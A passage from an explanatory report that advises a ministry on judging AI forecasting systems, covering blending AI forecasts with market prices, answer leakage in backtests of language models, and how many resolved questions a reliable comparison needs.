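Models' errors can be highly correlated even if the models share no flaw. If two forecasters both correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, their errors will be identical on every toss. Some of the 0.77 must come from unpredictable outcomes like these. Spiro's models also had no search tools. Whatever the cause, the ministry cannot treat three matching answers as three separate confirmations.

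A ministry can do better by choosing systems that differ. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a weaker forecaster with different errors can add more than a stronger one that duplicates what the group already has. It also describes an experiment in which discussion improved accuracy among different models but not among copies of the same one. In another experiment, giving each model its own share of the evidence prevented herding. The ministry could likewise give one system local-language news and another only economic data.

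### A test that a buyer can run

The ministry should first ask the supplier to run the system without the market price. The supplier has to leave the price out of the prompt, block betting and prediction-market sites, and check the search logs for articles that quote odds. The ministry should record the price at the moment the system makes its forecast, so that neither reflects newer information.

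*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) compared forecasts that models made with and without seeing an outside forecast, such as a market price. Seeing the outside forecast roughly halved what the models could add to it.

Once the questions resolve, the ministry can score the AI forecast and the price separately, and then score a blend of the two:

blend = price + w × (AI forecast − price)

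Here w is the reliance weight, the share given to the AI forecast. Suppose the ministry has five resolved questions.

| Question | Price | AI forecast | Did it happen? | Blend with w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceasefire by June? | 40% | 70% | Yes | 52% |
| Election postponed? | 20% | 50% | No | 32% |
| Border closed? | 50% | 20% | No | 38% |
| Aid convoy let through? | 80% | 50% | Yes | 68% |
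| Curfew in the capital? | 10% | 40% | No | 22% |
| **Brier score** | **0.140** | **0.158** | | **0.126** |

The AI forecaster was less accurate than the market price on three of the five questions and had a worse overall score. Blending its forecasts with the price still improved on the price alone, because its forecasts were closer to the outcome on the two questions that the market got most wrong. A system that copied the price exactly would have scored 0.140 and ranked above this forecaster, but blending it with the price would have changed nothing.

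To find the best weight, we subtract the price from both the AI forecast and the outcome on each question, then multiply the two differences. We add up these products and divide by the sum of the squared differences between the AI forecast and the price. In the example, this gives 0.18 / 0.45 = 0.4. Any weight between zero and twice the best weight improves on the price alone, and any higher weight does worse. Here the limit is 0.8, so replacing the price with the AI forecast, which is a weight of 1, would make the forecast less accurate.

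The example makes the AI forecaster look better than it should because it uses the same five questions to choose the weight and to test it. A weight chosen with hindsight can never make the blend look worse than the price. The ministry should set the weight on earlier questions and test it on later ones. When Vaticinus Research corrected for a similar bias, the models' apparent contribution fell by about three-quarters. The ministry should also recalibrate the price against the price's past record before making the comparison. Otherwise, the AI forecaster may get credit for an improvement that recalibration alone could have produced.

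Tiwari and colleagues ran this sort of test on 4,974 resolved questions, using four openly available models without search. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the recalibrated outside forecasts. But a blend that included the models' forecasts improved on the outside forecasts by 3.35%, lowering the Brier score from 0.0757 to 0.0732. The events had already happened, so the models' training data may have included some of the outcomes. On a later set of 1,173 questions, the gain was similar in size, but its confidence interval included zero.

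The gain came mainly from questions that few people had traded or forecast. The models' combined weight averaged 20% in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the fewest participants, and 3% in the quarter with the most. If the best weight is 3%, giving the AI forecast and the price equal weight will produce a worse result than using the price alone. A ministry therefore needs separate weights for busy and quiet markets.

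Decision makers should not use an AI system's stated confidence to decide how much weight to give its forecast. In Tiwari and colleagues' study, the models' stated confidence was no better than chance at identifying the questions on which they would beat the outside forecast. The models' past record on similar questions was a better guide, with an area under the curve of 0.68.

### When a copy is enough, and when there is nothing to copy

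Where a good crowd forecast exists, a faithful copy of it is also a good forecast. At the World Cup, betting $100 on the market favourite in every match would have earned $1,041, more than any of Ding's four AI systems made with their own bets. A system that finds the relevant market and reports its price can save an analyst time, especially if it can adapt the price to a slightly different question. The ministry only has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the market price is 8% and a system that has retrieved that price also forecasts 8%, the ministry has no more evidence than before.

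But most of the ministry's questions will not have a market. Alexander points out that prediction markets cover only a small sample of questions of general interest, and civil war in a small partner country is unlikely to be among them. Alur and colleagues warn that access to prices can hide how systems would perform in fields that have none. The relevant score is therefore the one a system gets without prices, which can be much worse. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tested models that had neither prices nor search. Their Brier scores were 1.61 to 2.64 times as high as those of market prices on the dates the models' training data ended.

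Search makes up for some of this. Without the price, it improved the Bridgewater system's score from 0.116 to 0.085 on the 76 market questions. But enough people were interested in those questions to support a market, so journalists and analysts had probably written about them too. A neglected country gets less coverage, so a system may have to rely on what it learned in training, where nobody can block the inherited errors. Even a good score with prices withheld may therefore overstate how accurate the system would be for such a country. Alexander lists how accuracy declines on unfamiliar kinds of forecast as an open question.

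The same test works without a market if the ministry replaces the price with the best forecast it already has, such as a base rate or a pooled estimate its analysts make before seeing the AI's answer. Tiwari and colleagues did this with statistical forecasts on 520 questions drawn from public data series, and adding the language models improved the Brier score from 0.174 to 0.169. Only 72 of those questions came from ACLED's conflict data, and the gain on these was too uncertain to rely on. Until the ministry has its own results, it has no measured weight for the AI forecast on conflict questions, and it should not use one from a test on elections or football.

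## Testing on past events without leaking the answers

The ministry could collect its own results on conflict, but if it asks each January whether civil war will break out that year in each of 50 fragile countries, it will need twenty years to gather 1,000 resolved forecasts. By then the supplier will have replaced the model many times. The supplier can instead run today's system on the past twenty years in an afternoon. This is a backtest, in which the system has to forecast past events as if their outcomes were unknown.

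Developers also test new versions on past events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the danger of temporal leakage, in which information from after the supposed forecast date reaches the system. Leakage raises the score in the backtest, but it cannot improve forecasts of next year's wars, because nobody has written about them yet.

### Outcomes in the training data

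Suppose the supplier asks a 2026 model to forecast, as if it were January 2023, whether war will break out in Sudan that year. War began that April, and the model's training data contain a huge amount of writing about it. Even if the model does not recall the war itself, having trained on later articles about Sudanese refugees in Chad could raise its forecast.

Some developers tell the model to ignore everything after the forecast date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this with nine models and about 470 Metaculus questions. The models did much better on questions that had resolved before their training cutoffs than on later ones, and the instruction removed only 48% of that advantage. It removed 91% on business questions but 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage. Gemini 2.5 Flash, told to use nothing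 from after 2022, still gave a 100% chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023, and cited the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments' votes to ratify, which took place after 2022.

Removing dates from the input doesn't hide the period either. In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026), a GPT-6 model was given undated snapshots of prices, policy settings and headlines from 147 different months. It identified the exact month 81% of the time and came within one month 99% of the time. The study's tests found no sign that its forecasts drew on this knowledge, but a supplier would have to run similar tests to make the same claim.

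A more careful supplier uses only questions that resolved after the model's training cutoff. This is much safer, although published cutoff dates are approximate. GPT-4o's official cutoff was October 2023, and it normally answered that it had no information about later events. When Paleka's team told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the date of that month's meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. This may have been a guess, since newspapers in October had already discussed a November meeting. Using only questions that resolved after the model's release is safer still, provided the supplier hasn't since added newer facts to the instructions that the model receives with every question.

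### Search results that slip past date filters

In a backtest, the supplier usually restricts the system's web search to pages dated before the forecast. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this restriction on 393 resolved Metaculus questions, collecting about 100 pages per question through Google's date filter. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained later information that gave strong evidence about the answer, and for 41% a page stated the answer outright. On DuckDuckGo the figures were 81% and 55%. A language model did the grading and agreed exactly with human graders on 76% of a sample, so the percentages are approximate.

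The conflict questions show how this happens. One question, dated November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a missile database that was first published in 2017 but updated through 2023. It also let through a 2016 article with a link in the margin to news of a launch in December 2023. For a question about NATO's membership, it returned a page supposedly last updated in 2020 that mentioned Finland joining in 2023. Omissions can also reveal answers. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, which showed that there had been none by 2024.

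Leaks were more common for older forecast dates because the pages had more time to change. About 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained some later information, compared with 27% for 2025. A ministry that wants to test a forecaster on many past wars has to go back a long way, which makes its backtest especially vulnerable to leaks.

To measure how leaks affect accuracy, the team gave an open model different sets of pages for 93 questions. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that strongly leaked the answer. All 93 questions had at least one page that stated the answer, so the average effect would be smaller in a backtest that also included questions without such pages.

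Deleting the pages that leak answers doesn't fully solve the problem, because the search engine also ranks old pages using what people find important now. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which hardly anyone outside the field would have looked for then.

Suppliers can audit their own systems for leaks and disclose the results, as Bridgewater did. Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of its system's search results contained later information. That low figure can mislead. If leaks occurred at random, a system that read 100 results for each question would meet at least one leak on 81% of questions, so the share of questions affected is the more useful figure. The team also found that removing suspect forecasts made no material difference to the system's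 score.

It is safer to save the search results while the question is still open. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) did this every two days for 150 prediction-market questions, using four commercial search services. When they repeated the same searches with date filters after the questions had settled, the new results came close to stating the outcome for up to 92% of the questions. With the saved results, changing the search service moved a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than changing the model did. A backtest that used one search service is therefore weak evidence of how well a product that uses another will forecast.

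Statistical offices revise their figures after publication, so data can leak answers just as articles can. A system that Google built appeared to forecast US COVID-19 hospital admissions 11% more accurately than the official combined forecast for the 2024–25 season. Bracher and Funk (2026) found in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* that the system had used corrected data, while the official forecasters had only the first, often wrong, reports. The two were equally accurate where the latest figure had barely changed, but Google's system was 31% better where the correction was 25% or more. Revised death tolls and growth figures could make a conflict forecaster look more accurate than it is in the same way.

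### Questions chosen with hindsight

A backtest can also leak answers through the choice of questions, even if the model has read nothing about the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a tester includes the question in a 2025 backtest, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

The same thing happened with "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", which appeared in a published backtest of questions that had resolved by January 2024. The question could have resolved that early only if war had broken out, so including it revealed the answer. Paleka's team found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in that backtest and at least 10% in another. A backtest can avoid it by including only questions that could have resolved either way by the time of the test. If the ministry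 backtests peace agreements in 2026, it can ask whether each one survived its first five years, but only for agreements signed at least five years earlier.

Questions written from old news reports have a different problem, because journalists mostly report things that happened. One dataset asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a specific block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand. Even crude classifiers answered more than 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly.

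Even when the other leaks are closed, hindsight can still affect which questions are selected. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) gave nine older models a frozen archive of Reddit posts and let them read only what users had posted before each forecast date. Reading the archive improved the Brier score of eight of the nine. But the team had first used the known outcomes to select markets on which Reddit held strong evidence. This suited a test of whether models can use evidence, but it makes the results a poor guide to questions with thin evidence. The team also balanced the answers, so that 49% were yes, compared with 17% in the original pool. A conflict backtest with equal numbers of wars and peaceful years would distort the ministry's picture even more, because real wars are much rarer.

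The ministry should choose countries by a rule that someone could have applied at the time, such as including every country that received its aid in a given year. If it picks the countries it now remembers as trouble spots, it will leave out those that looked just as fragile but stayed at peace.

### Why comparing scores before and after the cutoff fails

Testers usually check whether a model has memorised outcomes by comparing its scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. If it did better on the earlier questions, they suspect leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check is unreliable.

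They scored five leading models, each only on ForecastBench market questions that had resolved at least 30 days after its training cutoff, so none of the outcomes could have been in its training data. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half and measured how much its forecasts improved on the crowd's in each. Four of the five, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, did significantly better relative to the crowd on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061 Brier points, so the check would have wrongly flagged them as contaminated.

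Recency explains the gaps. A model whose training data end in December is well informed about the world in January, but by summer its knowledge of who holds office and which talks have collapsed is out of date. This gives it a legitimate advantage on early questions that looks just like leakage. When Zhang and Stadie scored all five models on the same short period, from March to July 2026, every gap became too small to be significant. GPT-5.5's gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008.

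A model that does equally well on questions from before and after its training cutoff may still have benefited from leakage. The older questions may have been harder for it, and leaked answers may have made up the difference.

Zhang and Stadie also prove that no number of backtest scores is enough to determine how accurate a forecaster would be without leakage. The observed error on older questions is the leak-free error minus the reduction due to leakage. An observed Brier score of 0.10 could mean a leak-free score of 0.10 with no leakage, a leak-free score of 0.25 that leakage lowered by 0.15, or in principle any leak-free score up to 1, the worst possible. Questions from after the cutoff do not help, because recency may make the leak-free error on them different from the leak-free error on older questions. A million more questions would measure the 0.10 more precisely but still not separate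 the two parts, so the tester needs information from outside the backtest.

### How much a partial leak is worth

A faint memory of the outcome does more damage than one might expect. Zhang and Stadie assume that leakage pulls the forecast part of the way from its honest value toward the true outcome:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Leakage moves a forecast a share w of the way from its leak-free value to the actual outcome, where w is 0 for no leakage and 1 for complete recall. The remaining gap between forecast and outcome is (1 − w) times the leak-free gap. The Brier score squares the gap, so the new score is (1 − w)² times the leak-free score. Leakage therefore lowers the score by a fraction 1 − (1 − w)², which equals w(2 − w).

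Suppose the honest forecast is 0.30 and the event happens. The honest score is (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49.

| Share of the way to the truth (w) | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.4900 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.3969 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.2401 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.1225 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

Under squared-error scoring, a leak that moves a forecast halfway to the actual outcome cuts the penalty by three-quarters. The reduction is larger when the forecast would have been further off without the leak, so leakage improves scores most on surprising events, which in a conflict backtest are the wars.

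In the earlier example, 8 of 100 fragile countries have a civil war. Without leakage, a system that can't tell the countries apart gives each one 8% and gets a Brier score of 0.0736. If leakage pulls each forecast halfway to the actual outcome, the system gives 54% to the eight countries that had wars and 4% to the rest. Its Brier score falls to 0.0184, and it ranks every country that had a war above every peaceful one. The ministry would see what looked like a superb early-warning system, although the system still couldn't tell which countries were at greater risk without the leaked answers.

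To test the formula, Zhang and Stadie planted a leak. They trained two copies of an open model on the same text, plus invented news reports about 988 forecasting questions. Only one model's reports included the outcomes. That model had no advantage on questions without reports. One report lowered its Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 copies of a report lowered it by 0.063. With 64 copies, the gain was 0.128 on the hardest fifth of questions and 0.010 on the easiest. The formula's predictions fell within the margin of error for seven of ten groups of questions. It predicted too large a gain on the hardest questions because the model learned less from the reports about them. The formula also doesn't account for misleading leaks, such as an early report that later proved false.

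### Two ways to measure the leak

The first remedy is to check for a sudden jump in error at the training cutoff. The tester collects questions that resolved within about 90 days on either side of the cutoff, scores each forecast against the crowd's, and compares the average scores just before and just after it. A model's general knowledge goes out of date gradually, but it can only have memorised outcomes from before the cutoff, so a jump in error there is probably due to leakage.

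This assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at that date, so it fails if the supplier has given the wrong cutoff or if the mix of questions changes. A real leak can also produce only a small jump, because some outcomes are practically settled before the cutoff, as when polls already point to a landslide, and because the web may have carried little about events from the final weeks before it. Above all, the jump measures leakage near the cutoff, so it cannot be used to correct a score on wars from ten years earlier.

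Li and colleagues found jumps of this kind. GPT-5.1's Brier score worsened by about 0.13 at its September 2024 cutoff, and DeepSeek-V3.2's worsened by about 0.17 at its January 2025 cutoff. These jumps are better evidence of memorised outcomes than the overall gap between scores before and after the cutoffs, which recency could partly explain.

The other remedy uses a control, a second model whose training data end before any of the test's outcomes. The tester runs both models on the same questions and measures how much each model's error rises from the earlier questions to the later ones. Suppose the error of the supplier's model rises by 0.06, from 0.10 to 0.16, and the control's rises by 0.04, from 0.14 to 0.18. The extra 0.02 is the estimated effect of leakage, so the supplier's corrected error on the earlier questions is 0.12.

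The control can be less accurate overall than the tested model, but its knowledge has to go out of date at the same rate. A weak model has little knowledge to lose, so its accuracy falls too slowly and the tested model looks contaminated. When Zhang and Stadie replaced a well-matched control with GPT-3.5 Turbo, one estimate rose from 0.020 to 0.055. A control whose accuracy falls too fast hides real leakage. The tester can check for both problems by comparing the two models' accuracy trends on questions that neither could have memorised.

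Neither remedy will fix the ministry's twenty-year backtest. A clean control would need a model whose training data end before the first question, and no capable language model is that old. Some researchers train new models only on text from before a chosen date, as in *DatedGPT* (2026), but a result for such a model does not apply to the one the supplier is selling.

A jump in error at the cutoff is good evidence that a model has absorbed outcomes, but it doesn't precisely measure how much they helped. In the test with the planted leak, the informed copy's error jumped by 0.052 at the artificial cutoff, although the reports had improved its forecasts by only 0.024 per question on average. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so that copy had also learned to expect "no" too often, which hurt its forecasts on later questions.

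### What the tests found on current models

Zhang and Stadie compared DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 with two models that had later cutoffs, and found no significant jump at any of the four models' own cutoffs. They then compared five models, including Kimi K2.6, with a matched control and found no significant leakage.

These results rule out only large leaks. The smallest effects the tests could reliably detect were between about 0.05 and 0.11 Brier points. On ForecastBench, superforecasters are only about 0.04 points better than ordinary people, so an undetected leak could still make a mediocre forecaster look like an excellent one.

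A more sensitive test did find signs of leakage. It used forecasts stored by ForecastBench that earlier OpenAI models made while the questions were still open, so those forecasts cannot contain leaks. Compared with them, GPT-5.5's error jumped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124), based on 60 questions before the cutoff and 339 after it. The earlier test had put the jump at only 0.034, probably because the comparison models' training data ran to January 2026 and could include the same outcomes. A ministry should therefore not accept a backtest of GPT-5.5 on events from just before its cutoff, and a supplier with a newer model needs to run its own test.

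### Tracing each claim to its date

Statistical tests can show that a backtest leaked without showing where. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (February 2026), Zhang, Chen and Stadie developed a method that examines the written reasons behind each forecast. It splits these reasons into single claims and searches for the earliest date on which the public could have known each one. The method measures each claim's influence by rerunning the model with different combinations of claims and averaging how much the forecast's score changes when that claim is included. It then calculates the share of total influence that comes from claims dated after the forecast.

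Suppose a forecast of war rests on three claims, about a failed harvest (with an influence of 0.10), a disputed election (0.15) and a mutiny (0.25). If the mutiny happened after the forecast date, the leakage rate is 0.25 / 0.50, or 50%. Weighting the claims equally would give 33%, which understates how much the forecast depended on the leak.

The team also built a filter that discards late claims, searches again and makes a new forecast only from the claims that pass. On 1,942 older questions, one open model had a leakage rate of 13.1% and a Brier score of 0.146 with date-filtered search. With the claim filter, the leakage rate fell to 1.8% and the Brier score worsened to 0.161. Performance dropped only slightly for Supreme Court rulings, where most of the relevant material is old, but dropped more for ranking shares at the start of the pandemic.

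The method is well suited to catching leaks from search, because an explanation that draws on a leaked page usually repeats a claim that someone can date. It is weaker at catching memorised outcomes. In Li and colleagues' study, 98.8% of the reasoning models' explanations contained no reference to later events, yet those models kept a larger advantage on old questions than the other models did. A model can argue plausibly from base rates for an outcome it has memorised, so an explanation that mentions no later events does not establish that the forecast was made without knowledge of the outcome.

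### What to demand from a supplier

A supplier who presents a backtest should be able to provide the following.

| Ask for | What the ministry should check |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, its cutoff and its release date | Does the score hold up on questions that resolved after the release date? |
| The saved search results | Did the supplier save them while the questions were open? If not, on what share of questions did a later page get through? |
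| The figures as first published | Did the system see any death toll or growth rate that officials corrected later? |
| The rule for choosing questions | Could someone have applied it at the time, and could every question have resolved either way? |
| An estimate of leakage, with its margin of error | How large a leak could the test have missed? |
| Every individual forecast with its reasons | Does most of the advantage come from a few surprising events? |

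The last item matters most for conflict. If the system gave a 54% chance to a war that specialists at the time considered very unlikely, the ministry should ask which evidence from before the war justified the higher figure. A real early warning will rest on reports that existed then. If the supplier can't produce any, the ministry should recalculate the score without that case and see how much of the system's advantage is left.

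A supplier who cannot answer these questions may still have a good system. The year after the flawed COVID-19 comparison, a revised version of Google's system submitted its forecasts in real time and came first for all three diseases in the contest. But the ministry should give an unexplained backtest no weight when deciding how far to rely on the system. It can instead ask the supplier to submit dated forecasts on the ministry's own questions before anyone knows the answers.

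## How many outcomes a verdict needs

Early results from the supplier's dated forecasts can easily mislead the ministry about whether the system beats what it already has. In a simulation for Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, one forecaster always gave the true probability and another was off by an average of 6.5 percentage points. Over 50 questions, the worse forecaster came out ahead about 24% of the time.

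The number of outcomes the ministry needs depends on the size of the true gap between two forecasters and how much the difference in their scores varies from question to question. Researchers usually want enough questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, a probability known as the test's statistical power.

### From a published interval to a sample size

In spring 2026, Metaculus' bot team trailed its Pros by 1.25 points over 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37. Those figures are enough to work out how many questions it would take to confirm a gap that size.

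| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Half the width of the interval | (2.37 + 4.87) / 2 | 3.62 |
| Standard error of the average | 3.62 / 1.984 | 1.825 |
| Spread per question | 1.825 × √99 | 18.16 |
| Questions needed | (1.96 + 0.84)² × 18.16² / 1.25² | about 1,650 |

The standard error is the typical distance between a 99-question average and the true average. The 95% interval extends 1.984 standard errors each way. The last row uses a formula from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of language-model tests. In that formula, 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% and 0.84 sets the power at 80%.

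With 99 questions, Metaculus had about a 10% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.25 points and could reliably detect only gaps of about 5 points or more. Detecting a 1.25-point gap reliably would take about 1,650 questions, which Metaculus would need more than five years to collect at three seasons a year.

The spread is so large because a few questions have a big effect on the average. Metaculus reports that the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

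The number of questions needed to show that a forecaster beats a market price quadruples when the forecaster's advantage halves. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) calculated that a Brier advantage of 0.02 takes 348 questions to show, 0.01 takes 1,392 and 0.005 takes 5,567, assuming events with a chance near 50% and forecasts about 15 points away from the price. They also simulated a tournament of about 350 questions. Three of the simulated forecasters worked from the true probabilities and beat the market by 0.003 to 0.005, but none of those leads was statistically significant.

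The ministry can use fewer questions if it scores both forecasters on the same ones. As Karger and colleagues explain, even a tiny advantage will be detectable if it is the same on every question, however much the difficulty varies. Repeated runs also help because they average out a model's own randomness, although ten forecasts of one war can still be tested against only one outcome. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, using ten answers per question instead of one cut the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

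### Rare events

Suppose the true chance of a coup is 2% a year in each of many countries. One forecaster always gives 2% and another always gives 4%. For each country that has no coup that year, their squared errors are 0.0004 and 0.0016, so the better forecaster gains 0.0012. For each country that has one, the errors are 0.9604 and 0.9216, so the better forecaster loses 0.0388. One coup therefore cancels the lead built up over about 32 cases without one.

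On average, the better forecaster leads by 0.98 × 0.0012 − 0.02 × 0.0388 = 0.0004. The spread is 0.0056 by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's formula, which multiplies twice the difference between the forecasts by √(0.02 × 0.98). The ministry therefore needs 2.8² × (0.0056 / 0.0004)² cases, or about 1,500. If it follows 50 countries, collecting that many will take about 30 years.

The number of events matters more than the number of cases. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) compared two forecasts for 10,000 map cells. One gave each cell a 0.1% chance of an earthquake and the other gave a third of that. The Brier score clearly favoured the higher forecast only if more than 12 cells had an earthquake. If 0.1% is correct, about ten cells will have one, and the chance of more than 12 is about 21%, so even 10,000 cases would usually leave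 the comparison undecided.

A reader of Metaculus' simulation asked whether a gap too small to detect after 100 questions matters. It probably doesn't for many everyday questions, but it can when a small difference in the forecast changes a decision. If the ministry should evacuate its staff whenever the risk exceeds 3%, it will evacuate them on a forecast of 4% but not on a forecast of 2%.

### What the Brier and logarithmic scores hide

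The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, the type Metaculus uses. The table shows how much worse each wrong forecast scores, on average, than a correct forecast of 2%.

| Forecast when the true chance is 2% | Extra Brier penalty | Extra logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.0004 | 0.006 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.004 |
| 0.2% | 0.0003 | 0.028 |
| 0% | 0.0004 | Infinite |

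The Brier score depends on the absolute size of the error, so 0% and 4% score equally well on average here. Serafini and colleagues point out that 0% scores better than any forecast more than twice the true chance. *The problem with the Brier score* gives the example of an event with a 10% chance, for which 0% scores better than 25%. The correct probability still gets the best score on average, so the paper goes too far in concluding that the score cannot be trusted to pick the better of two forecasts. But a good Brier score can hide false reassurance, because a system can earn one by giving almost no chance to every disaster.

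The logarithmic score depends on ratios, so it heavily penalises a forecaster who gives a near-zero probability to an event that then happens. One such miss can outweigh hundreds of good forecasts. A supplier can limit this penalty by never letting the system give a probability below 1%, which improves the score without making the system any better at spotting danger.

Serafini and colleagues suggest the logarithmic score for alarm systems, where overconfidence can lead to deaths, and the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous. Both scores still need a long record. With the logarithmic score, telling a probability of 2% from one of 4% takes about 1,950 cases. The ministry should calculate both scores and also review each event that happened alongside the probability the system gave it.

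### Cases that share a cause

All these numbers are for independent cases. Coups in neighbouring countries may not be independent, because one food-price shock can destabilise a whole region and one coup can encourage another. If a single crisis leads to three coups, the forecaster who always gives 4% gains three times from one piece of evidence. Monthly forecasts about the same war have the same problem.

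When cases come in equal groups, the number of independent cases they are worth is

total cases / (1 + (cases per group − 1) × correlation)

The correlation is between the score differences of two cases in the same group. Suppose the ministry has 1,500 cases in 50 groups of 30, each group covering one region in one period, with a correlation of 0.1. Those cases are equivalent to about 385 independent cases (1,500 / 3.9). Adding more countries to the same 50 groups cannot raise the equivalent number above 500, so the ministry would need more regions or more years.

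*Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) found the same limit in election forecasting. Each election produces results in 50 states, but polling errors tend to affect many states at once. In the paper's simulation, it took 14 to 22 elections, or 56 to 88 years, to distinguish a perfect forecaster from four competitors by their state-level Brier scores. The simulation kept political conditions fixed, which makes the comparison easier than it would be in reality.

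The correction can be large even in tests with thousands of questions. Miller examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the test was only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that ForecastBench's tests treat questions as independent and may therefore overstate confidence in the results, though the benchmark's wide range of topics offers some protection. A ministry whose questions all concern one region lacks that protection, so it should report the number of separate crises alongside the number of questions.

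### Lucky winners

Suppose the ministry tests 20 systems that are no better than its base rate, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The ministry can instead require a p-value below 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, but it will then need almost twice as many questions for the same power. Choosing the best system on one set of questions and testing only that system on a new set usually takes fewer questions.

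Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a tournament with 300 forecasters and 100 questions. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate forecasters never won. Their probabilities were all nearly the same, and so were their scores. Less accurate forecasters gave more varied probabilities, and there were so many of them that a few erred, by chance, toward the actual outcomes.

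This result depends on Aldous's assumptions. When he made even the best forecasters somewhat inaccurate, the winners came from nearer the top. His forecasters also made independent errors, whereas AI systems tend to share errors, which makes lucky outliers less likely. Still, first place in a large tournament is weaker evidence of skill than a win in a match between two forecasters named in advance. In Aldous's simulation, a forecaster with a typical error of 10 points beat one with a typical error of 15 points in 78% of such matches.

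### Showing that two forecasters are equally good

Finding no significant gap between two forecasters does not show that they are equally good, and Metaculus warns readers not to mistake its spring result for a tie.

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) shows that a non-significant result can be weak evidence that there is no effect. It tested on 202 questions whether AI models forecast better after seeing each other's reasoning. Among different models with the same information, the average logarithmic penalty fell significantly, by 0.020 (p = 0.017). When each model had different information, the penalty fell slightly more, by 0.022, but this was not significant (p = 0.182) because the changes varied twice as much from question to question.

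To show that two forecasters are about equally good, the ministry needs an equivalence test. It first sets a margin, the largest gap in performance it would consider unimportant. Once the questions resolve, it calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap. If the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin, the ministry can treat the forecasters as equivalent. The interval is 90% because the method combines two tests, one in each direction, each with a 5% error rate.

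Suppose the ministry had set a margin of 5 points before the Metaculus seasons. On yes-or-no questions, a 5-point difference means one team gives the actual outcome about 5% less probability than the other, such as 66.5% instead of 70%. The spring result has a 90% interval of about −4.3 to 1.8, so it would pass with this margin but fail with a margin of 3.

The summer result is weaker evidence of equality, even though its gap is smaller, at only 0.26 points. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 in spring. The 90% interval is roughly −5.5 to 5, so the summer result narrowly fails.

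The ministry has to set the margin before it sees the results. Otherwise it could pick one wide enough to pass. The margin should depend on the decision, for example on how much accuracy the ministry would give up for a cheaper forecast. A narrower margin requires more questions. With the spring season's spread, two equally good teams would need about 110 questions to have an 80% chance of passing with a 5-point margin, and about 700 with a 2-point margin.

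Often the ministry only needs to know that the AI forecaster is not much worse than its analysts, so only the unfavourable end of the interval has to lie within the margin. If the interval includes both zero and gaps large enough to matter, the right verdict is that the ministry does not know yet.

### What 10, 100 and 1,000 outcomes can settle

The table applies the same formulas to records of different lengths, assuming the questions are independent. The Brier column uses Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's assumptions about the forecasts, and the Metaculus column uses the spring season's spread. The figures for ten questions are rough.

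| Resolved questions | Smallest Brier gap a test would usually detect | Smallest gap in Metaculus' score | Expected number of events with a 2% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 16 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.037 | 5 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.012 | 1.6 | 20 |

Ten outcomes can expose gross overconfidence but can't establish skill. If a system gives each of ten events a 95% chance and three fail to happen, it is almost certainly overconfident, because a calibrated system would have three or more failures only about 1% of the time. But if none of ten countries has a coup, the true risk could still be as high as 26%.

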